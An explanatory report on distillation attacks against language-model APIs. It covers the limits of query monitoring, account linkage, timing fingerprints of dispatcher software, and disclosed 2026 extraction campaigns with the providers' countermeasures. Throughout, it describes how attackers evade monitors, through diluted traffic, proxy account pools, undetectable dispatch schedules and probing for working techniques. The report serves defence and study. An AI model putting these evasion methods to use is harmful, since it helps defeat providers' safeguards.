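| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

When Khilar gave the plain version the correct 50 accounts, their score was above the threshold at every size. The search failed because some groups of ordinary users agreed with one another more strongly than the attackers did. Multi-outlier selection solved this by examining more groups.

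However, it did so only with thresholds that no provider could set. With a threshold based on past traffic, its best false-alarm rate in groups of 5,000 or more accounts was 5% instead of 1%, and it caught only 3% to 10% of diluted campaigns. At attacker shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that kept false alarms in clean weeks low enough and also caught campaigns reliably. Dividing a large service into small groups doesn't help, because each group may then contain only one attacker, and every detector failed in 352 tests of that arrangement.

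Combining different weeks probably made the task easier than it would be on a real service, because it broke up groups of honest users who had been interested in the same thing at the same time. The high detection rates in the last column are therefore likely to be optimistic, even for idealised results.

### What undetected campaigns gained

To measure what attackers would learn, Khilar trained a small, 360-million-parameter language model on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. Before this training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. Training on data from an undiluted maths campaign of 3,000 queries raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The most successful campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% of the undiluted campaign's gain. The campaign designed to be least detectable raised it by only 2.2 points.

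The test had only 400 problems, so a difference of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers, and Khilar trained each model only twice. The answers also came from existing data sets and chat logs, not from a model under attack.

Evading detection did not reduce the attacker's gains when the attacker's model already had the skill. Another small model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths queries and no more from 900. It gained just as much when the queries were diluted with ordinary prompts. The 42% limit therefore applies only to an attacker who needs many answers to teach a model something new.

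The attacker's model had already learned a considerable amount before even a prompt alarm. In an undiluted campaign, it had typically gained 8.8 points by the first weekly alarm, and 12.7 points by the first alarm from the slower rule, which adds up evidence over several weeks. After 10,000 queries, or about six weeks, it would have gained 15.9 points.

### When ordinary users look like a campaign

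The monitor can find a campaign only if the attackers stand out more than the most distinctive group of honest users. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. In a controlled experiment on an image classifier, the attackers' queries were 26 to 30 times as concentrated as unrelated ones. Queries from clusters of ten honest users with a shared narrow interest were 83 to 159 times as concentrated, and adding these clusters reduced detection from 100% to zero.

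If an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign, there is a hard limit on detection:

detection rate ≤ α / π

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and π is the share of ordinary weeks in which such a group appears. Suppose the provider accepts one false alarm in 100 weeks, and a class of students behaves like the campaign in 50 of them. Any test that flags the campaign must flag the students equally often. It can raise an alarm in only one of their 50 weeks, so it can detect the campaign at most 2% of the time. If the students appear in 10 weeks out of 100, the limit rises to 10%.

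This limit applies to every test that uses only the queries, however much computation the test uses. It matters most when attackers pass on requests from real customers, because those queries may be indistinguishable from other users' queries. Khilar did not simulate such campaigns.

A provider can measure how coordinated its honest users are. Khilar compared the strongest agreement between accounts in real traffic with the strongest agreement after shuffling queries between those accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the earlier weeks and 2.22 in the untouched weeks, even though both sets came from the same chat service. A detection rate measured in one year may therefore not hold in the next.

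### How long a small difference takes to detect

If the campaign differs even slightly from honest traffic, patience helps. For independent weeks and a campaign that continues unchanged, the best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much evidence an average week provides. For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6. If the provider records only whether a weekly alarm occurred, then

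D = b ln(b / a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b) / (1 − a))

where a is the chance of an alarm in a clean week and b the chance in a week with a campaign. With a = 1%, the result depends strongly on b:

| Chance of an alarm with a campaign | D | Average time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.19 | 1.4 weeks |
| 50% | 1.61 | 2.9 weeks |
| 10% | 0.14 | 32 weeks |
| 2% | 0.004 | 23 years |

A practical test is somewhat slower because it has to estimate what is normal from a limited history. With 320 past samples, one week can contribute at most 2.24 towards the 4.6 needed for detection. Two weeks can contribute at most 4.48, so even an obvious campaign takes three weeks to detect.

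The same mathematics limits how much an attacker can collect without being noticed. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries is useful to the attacker. Over n queries, the attacker can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

useful queries to the pn that ordinary users would have sent anyway. In WildChat, 1.48% of queries were useful for learning maths. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in 12 weeks, of which 291 would be useful at the ordinary rate. The formula allows about 51 more. Because of the square root, sending four times as many queries only doubles that allowance.

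The square-root limit assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. An attacker can do better against a monitor that has to find them. Khilar calculated a separate limit for a monitor that can tell which accounts belong to users interested in maths, but not which of those users are attackers. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 0.25% of them belonging to such users, about 14 attacking accounts could pose as maths users for 12 weeks before the monitor detected the increase. Both limits assume perfect monitors, so attackers on real services can probably do more before being detected.

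### A limit on efficient monitors

A campaign can also be impossible to recognise in practice even when its queries differ from honest ones. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed how to learn certain functions using queries that, to an observer, seem to reveal nothing more than random examples would. The observer may see every query and answer but must run in polynomial time, so its running time can't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

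The method relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of zeros and ones, such as 1011. For an input such as 1101, the answer is 0 if both strings have a 1 in an even number of the same positions, and 1 if that number is odd. Here there are two such positions, so the answer is 0. If all the answers are correct, a few random inputs are enough to work out the secret by solving equations. If a small random share of the answers is wrong, the equations contradict one another, and cryptographers believe that no efficient method can recover a long secret from random examples. A learner who can choose the inputs can still recover the secret.

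In 2023, Karchmer used this idea to prove a limit on defences that look for extraction in the distribution of a client's queries. For models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest clients use the model freely and stop every efficient extraction attack. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography, that learning parity with noise remains hard even for algorithms with far more than polynomial time.

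Karchmer's theorem rules out a guarantee against all attackers, but a detector could still catch most of the attacks in use. The theorem also doesn't provide an attack on a particular language model, and an attack that is efficient in theory could still need more queries than a provider's cap allows. Nor does it rule out defences that use other evidence, such as who pays for an account, or services that turn away some honest clients.

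### Linking accounts through payment and network records

Account linkage uses evidence outside the queries, such as a shared payment card, network address or device, to show that several accounts belong to one actor. The provider can then add up their queries and apply limits to the whole group. Linkage works whatever queries the accounts send, but each kind of evidence links only accounts that have it in common.

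Query monitoring becomes much more useful once linkage has found part of a campaign. Khilar gave the monitor 15 of the 50 attacking accounts and had it add the 50 accounts whose topics most closely matched theirs. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, this recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. The search is easier because the monitor no longer has to determine which of many coordinated groups is suspicious.

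That result used idealised thresholds and assumed the provider knew the campaign's size. If all 50 additions are new accounts, at least 15 must belong to honest users, because only 35 attacking accounts remain to be found. An investigator should therefore treat the list as accounts to check.

Investigators can also start from the queries. A query-based alarm flags a few accounts that very likely belong to attackers, and the payment records of those accounts may lead to the campaign's other accounts.

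### Recognising the software that distributes the queries

An attacker with dozens of accounts needs software to decide which account sends each request. Khilar calls this software a dispatcher. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (November 2026), Khilar tested whether dispatchers leave a recognisable pattern in when each request arrives and when its answer finishes, both of which a provider can record for every request.

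Many dispatchers make accounts take turns. Suppose one program uses two accounts and always has exactly one request running. Each account is busy half the time, but the total never changes. With two independent users, the total would vary between zero, one and two. A simple ratio captures the difference:

R = variance of the total number of running requests / sum of the variances for each account

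R is 0 for the two alternating accounts and 1 for independent users. If eight copies of a program are each busy 80% of the time and choose randomly among 40 accounts, R is (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2.

Timing worked best for extending a list of known attackers. The method starts with 20% of a campaign's accounts and ranks all others by how well the timing of their activity fits with that of the known accounts. Timing measures include, for example, whether an account is busy when the known ones are idle, or starts a request within a second of one of them finishing. To choose the best measure, the method hides each known account in turn and tests which measure would have found it.

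Khilar tried this on logs from Chutes, a public platform that runs language models. The logs contained no confirmed campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones to three separate hours of real traffic, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. After 20 minutes, for four types of dispatcher, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen real account 94% to 100% of the time.

Even a figure of 95% can leave many honest accounts near the top. With 3,000 honest accounts, an average of 150 would rank above a given campaign account. In an earlier test with 703 accounts, Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the list as the campaign contained. Of these, 72% belonged to the campaign when its dispatcher chose accounts at random, but only 29% did when the dispatcher preferred the least busy account.

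Searching for campaigns was much less reliable with no known accounts to start from. A search of all accounts failed to find a simulated campaign in any of the three hours. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in one hour. If a program had distributed those requests at random, the counts would typically have varied by about 14 either way. Counts this close together suggest that a program was using the accounts in strict rotation. A later search of only the busier accounts found a similar group of 56.

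Nobody knows whether these groups were doing anything wrong. Software that shares several accounts among many users could produce the same pattern. In Khilar's tests, a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts looked exactly like a campaign, and the method identified all ten. If there are ten honest groups using such software for every extraction campaign, only 1 in 11 groups found through timing alone will be an attacker's. Khilar therefore recommends starting from accounts that other evidence has connected to extraction.

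Timing can link accounts that payment and network records do not. Accounts that an attacker bought or stole separately may have nothing in common except the program that uses them.

Some ways of distributing queries can't be detected from timing, because their timing is statistically identical to that of independent honest clients. How much they slow the attacker depends on the provider's limits. When each account could send 15 requests a minute, attackers could hide with almost no loss of speed. With a limit of three a minute, and only eight requests running at once, the best hidden arrangement kept 55% to 61% of the speed of ordinary rotation. So a rate limit that can't stop an attacker with many accounts may still make that attacker slower or easier to find.

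### Testing a suspected connection

A provider that suspects a group of accounts can also run an experiment. In one of Khilar's timing tests, the server randomly delayed the end of some answers by 0.15 seconds and checked whether requests from other accounts then started later. If the accounts are unrelated, delaying an answer to one can't affect when the others send requests, so the provider can calculate exactly how often chance would produce the same result. None of 50 groups of simulated human users produced a false alarm at the 1% level in either of the first two runs. The test connected accounts under several common dispatchers, but fairly small changes to the attackers' software defeated it.

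*The Limits of Query Monitoring* describes a slower experiment, in which the provider restricts a flagged group in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether the group's work moves to other accounts. In 12-week simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, unless the flagged group already contained all the attackers. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of their output. But an honest team that automatically switched to its other accounts triggered the test 82% to 98% of the time. The provider would also have slowed about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it caught.

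## What enforcement by AI companies achieved in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures for real campaigns against their models. Most of these figures come from the companies' own logs, which outsiders can't inspect. Unlike a researcher running a simulation, a company has to work out which accounts belong to the attacker, so it can count only the queries it has recognised as part of a campaign.

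### The first disclosures

Google reported that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models. Google calls this intellectual property theft and blames companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which relays an NBC News report. At one cent each, 100,000 answers would cost $1,000, which even a small company could afford. The prompt count is a total for the campaign, so it doesn't show how many accounts took part, how long they were active or how many answers they had collected when Google noticed.

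On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of using "obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. These accusations don't include a count of queries, so they can't show how well OpenAI's monitoring worked.

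### Three campaigns and 16 million exchanges

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported on 23 February 2026 came from three separate campaigns:

| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Evidence against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
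| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The traffic differed from normal use in its volume, repetitive structure and concentration on a few valuable skills, mainly coding, tool use and reasoning. Anthropic identified the companies mostly from other records, such as network addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

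Anthropic gave no start or end dates for the three campaigns, but it reported detecting MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic valued the chance to follow a campaign from data collection to the launch of the copy. If Anthropic had already detected the campaign when MiniMax switched models, some of the 13 million exchanges took place after detection.

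Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Anthropic also built classifiers to recognise extraction and shared technical evidence with other companies and the authorities. It tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three routes fraudsters had most often used to open accounts.

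### Alibaba's campaign

In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models, of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala) attributes the figures to a letter that Anthropic sent to US lawmakers. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the exchanges took place between April and June.

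Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At least 122 million of these can't have been in the June count, and sending them would have taken about 41 days even at the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Either Alibaba continued for weeks after the period the letter covered, or Anthropic hadn't yet recognised much of the traffic when it wrote to lawmakers.

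The campaign mainly targeted Claude's written reasoning. Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request, which should have made the traffic fairly easy to recognise. Much of it came through a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, another Chinese company, so linking accounts to one network doesn't establish which company sent each query.

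Anthropic reported disrupting campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. One of them first sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique for obtaining Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Blocking individual requests therefore didn't end the campaign at the testing stage.

Some laboratories bought saved conversations with Claude from resellers, including proxy-service operators who had often recorded their customers' exchanges without consent. Others secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. Khilar's limit on detection implies that a monitor that reads only the queries has little chance of catching either practice, because the queries come from ordinary users. Payment and network records might still reveal the reseller.

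### OpenAI's campaign of July 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, gives the sequence of events:

| Date | What OpenAI saw or did |
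|---|---|
| 1 July | Low-level activity, which then grew gradually |
| 24 and 25 July | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit one extraction pattern |
| 28 July | 15,000 suspicious users, and the operation "fully disrupted" |

The campaign ran for about four weeks. During the two days in late July, users sent an average of four prompts each. PRADA would have needed about 100 prompts from a user before running its first test, so OpenAI must have relied on a pattern shared by many users or visible in single prompts.

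Johnson writes that OpenAI "first spotted" the activity on 1 July, but OpenAI says only that its "earliest observed activity" dates from the first week of July. Investigators may have found those early prompts later, by searching old logs. In that case, OpenAI may have stopped the campaign within days of detecting it, rather than the nearly four weeks that Johnson's date implies.

OpenAI banned the accounts, strengthened its controls on new registrations, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug that had exposed the reasoning. Fixing the bug probably mattered more than the bans, because it also stopped accounts that OpenAI hadn't found from using this method.

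### How many queries each account sent

The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account (16 million divided by 24,000). The averages for the other campaigns vary widely:

| Campaign | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts or users | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in Anthropic's February report | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Moonshot's part of these | 3.4 million | Hundreds | At least 3,400 |
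| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 in one day |
| OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in two days |

The detectors in earlier sections need between 50 and 1,500 queries to produce a result, so 670 queries from one account would be enough for some but not others. At the average rate on Alibaba's busiest day, an account would reach 100 queries in about three hours and 1,500 in less than two days.

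An average can hide large differences between accounts. If 1,000 of the 24,000 accounts in the February report had sent 10,000 queries each and the other 23,000 had sent about 260 each, the average would still be about 670. A detector that needs 1,500 queries from an account could then classify only 4% of the accounts, but those accounts would have sent more than 60% of the queries. If every account had sent the same number, the detector could classify none of them. Moonshot's heavier use suggests the real traffic was uneven.

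If a detector had closed each of the 24,000 accounts after exactly 100 queries, the attackers would still have collected 2.4 million answers, 15% of the actual total. To collect all 16 million, they would have needed 160,000 accounts. Early detection would therefore have made the campaigns considerably more expensive, by an amount that depends on what a proxy service pays to open each new account.

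The proxy networks also make extraction harder to detect because they mix its queries with those of other customers. Liu and colleagues found that a detector with a small window nearly always misses extraction when it accounts for only 5% or 10% of an account's queries.

### Warning signs from US agencies

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. They also reported that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

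The agencies advise AI companies to monitor three signals in particular, along with unusual prompts and networks:

- **Use compared with the subscription.** A subscription priced for one person looks suspicious if it is in heavy use day and night, as it might be when a whole team shares it.
- **Maximum use by a new account.** Most new customers try a few requests first, while an account opened for extraction may use its full allowance immediately.
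- **Throughput on the scale of a large company.** An account in one person's name shouldn't normally produce as much traffic as a business with thousands of users.

A provider can check all three signals without reading any prompts, and the second could flag an account on its first day. But each signal can have innocent causes. For example, a company that moves a finished product from another provider will use its new account heavily from the start. The signals would also have missed most of the users in OpenAI's July campaign if they sent only four prompts in two days.

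The first of the agencies' three recommendations is to detect and stop suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, using signals such as these. The second is to alter responses subtly when a provider suspects extraction, to make them less useful as training data. NSA, CISA and FBI also report that the companies collecting the responses test their quality to detect such countermeasures. An attacker who runs these tests may notice the change sooner than an honest customer whom the provider flagged by mistake.

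The third recommendation is that model providers, cloud companies and API aggregators (services that offer many companies' models) share information. This responds to a practice the agencies describe, in which an attacker's software automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one. Aggregators also hide user details from the model's owner, so the owner may need their help to link accounts that belong to one campaign.

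Some details in the advisory are questionable. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without using an API. These details are a reason not to treat every item in the lists as established, but they don't undermine the general accusation.

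### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a summary by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence.

One set of rules restricts access to the models' reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier context of a conversation. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rules don't require identifying an attacker, so they work regardless of how many accounts a campaign has.

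The second layer is a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks or repairs them. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, close to the rate for the safeguard against Claude helping to develop biological weapons. Unlike PRADA or MMD, the classifier doesn't need a long record of each client's queries, so it could stop an attempt on an account's first request if it detected the technique.

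The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract the reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, but only where the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge alone would hardly deter a large company. At one cent each, the 12,000 test requests in the earlier campaign would have cost $120 even if Anthropic had blocked and charged for every one. The tighter limits probably matter more, because they slow the search for a technique that works.

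许 also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after their attacks began.

### What the October figures measure

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 99% less data | The fall in the amount of data that distillers extract | How much extraction Anthropic fails to recognise |
| Under 0.1% false positives | Probably the share of legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly flags | The share of extraction attempts it misses |
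| Tens of thousands of bans | Accounts closed because of distillation | How many new accounts replaced them |
| Less than two hours | The time from the start of an attack to a ban, for some accounts | The usual time, and the number of answers collected by then |

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the first figure more precisely, quoting Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure doesn't count Claude's final answers, which an attacker can still collect and train on.

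A total like this can fall because each attempt yields less, because Anthropic closes accounts sooner, or because attackers have moved to another company's model. According to 许, Anthropic warns that attackers will turn to less protected models if other providers don't build similar defences. Anthropic's figures would then improve even if the attackers were collecting as much as before.

A copy trained on less of a model's reasoning may still be useful. In Anthropic's own test, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, so hiding the full reasoning lowered the copy's score by 8.6 percentage points. These scores don't show how much the model learned from the summaries, because they don't include its score before training.

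Anthropic calls the reduction "early evidence" and announced it only six weeks after the cut-off date for new accounts. It is not yet clear whether the reduction will last as attackers adapt. In the campaigns of the preceding months, attackers repeatedly found new ways to extract the reasoning after Anthropic blocked the old ones.

### What the defences cost honest customers and Anthropic

The new rule on editing a conversation's context requires some developers to change their software. Developers may have good reasons to edit the context, such as shortening a long exchange.

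The classifier will also block some legitimate requests. If the 0.1% refers to single requests, which seems likely, a customer who sends 50,000 requests a month could have up to 50 wrongly blocked. At one cent each, the charge would be at most 50 cents, but an unexpected failure in the customer's product could cost far more, especially if the same kind of request failed every time. The 0.1% is also an average over all customers, so a company whose work often involves asking Claude to explain its reasoning may have a much higher rate.

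Anthropic also loses money when it blocks distillers, because they pay for their queries. According to 许, the company has given up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens by turning this traffic away. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, a trillion tokens would be a billion exchanges, though long coding tasks use many more tokens each. Anthropic acknowledges that providers have a financial incentive to do nothing. This makes its evidence that it turns attackers away somewhat more credible, but customers of other providers can't assume that those providers will do the same.

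### The accusations and the word "attack"

The companies' disclosures give only one side of these cases. Anthropic's February report includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this attribution and declined to share more for security reasons. He asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply.

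The US government has made similar accusations. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum that describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". This matches the companies' figures but may not independently confirm them, because the memorandum came two months after Anthropic's report and may rest partly on what the companies had told officials.

The word "attack" is also open to objection. The Decoder introduced Google's and OpenAI's complaint about data theft with the sarcastic aside "yes, you read that right", presumably because AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The word also suggests a break-in. The operators in OpenAI's case sent prompts and received answers, in violation of its terms of service. OpenAI stated that they didn't break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct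 access to stored conversations.

The strongest argument for calling distillation an "attack" is how the attackers got access. According to Anthropic's September report, proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. These practices harm people unconnected to either company, whether or not training on a model's answers is wrong. The argument doesn't apply to a customer who pays with its own card and breaks only the ban on distillation. That is a breach of contract, and calling it an attack makes it sound like a computer crime.

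Evidence of a stolen card justifies closing an account at once, even if its queries look ordinary.

### Did any company stop a campaign early?

AI companies disrupted the disclosed campaigns only after a lot of data had been taken, not within the first few hundred queries. The campaigns with a published total had collected between 100,000 and 151 million answers. OpenAI hasn't given a total for the July operation, but it observed 16,000 matching prompts in two days, three days before stopping it.

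The public record of enforcement is biased towards large campaigns, because companies tend to publish their most notable cases. If a provider closes one account after 200 suspicious queries, it may never learn whether a campaign was beginning, and it has little reason to announce the ban. Providers could therefore be stopping many campaigns early without any of them appearing in a public report.

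Individual accounts may well have lost access early. OpenAI banned the 4,000 users after only four prompts each, if they sent no more than it counted on 24 and 25 July. Anthropic's fastest bans are harder to judge because the number of queries an account sends in two hours can vary widely. It would send about 70 at the average rate on Alibaba's busiest day, but at full speed on Anthropic's lowest standard tier it could send about 50,000 one-cent queries before reaching the monthly spending cap.

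The bans didn't end the campaigns, because the attackers had other accounts ready. Anthropic's October results are the best evidence so far that a provider can greatly reduce what a campaign collects. The company combined bans with restrictions on the reasoning and blocking of individual requests. To show that it can also stop a campaign early, a company would have to publish how many answers the campaign had received by the first alarm and how many more it received afterward.
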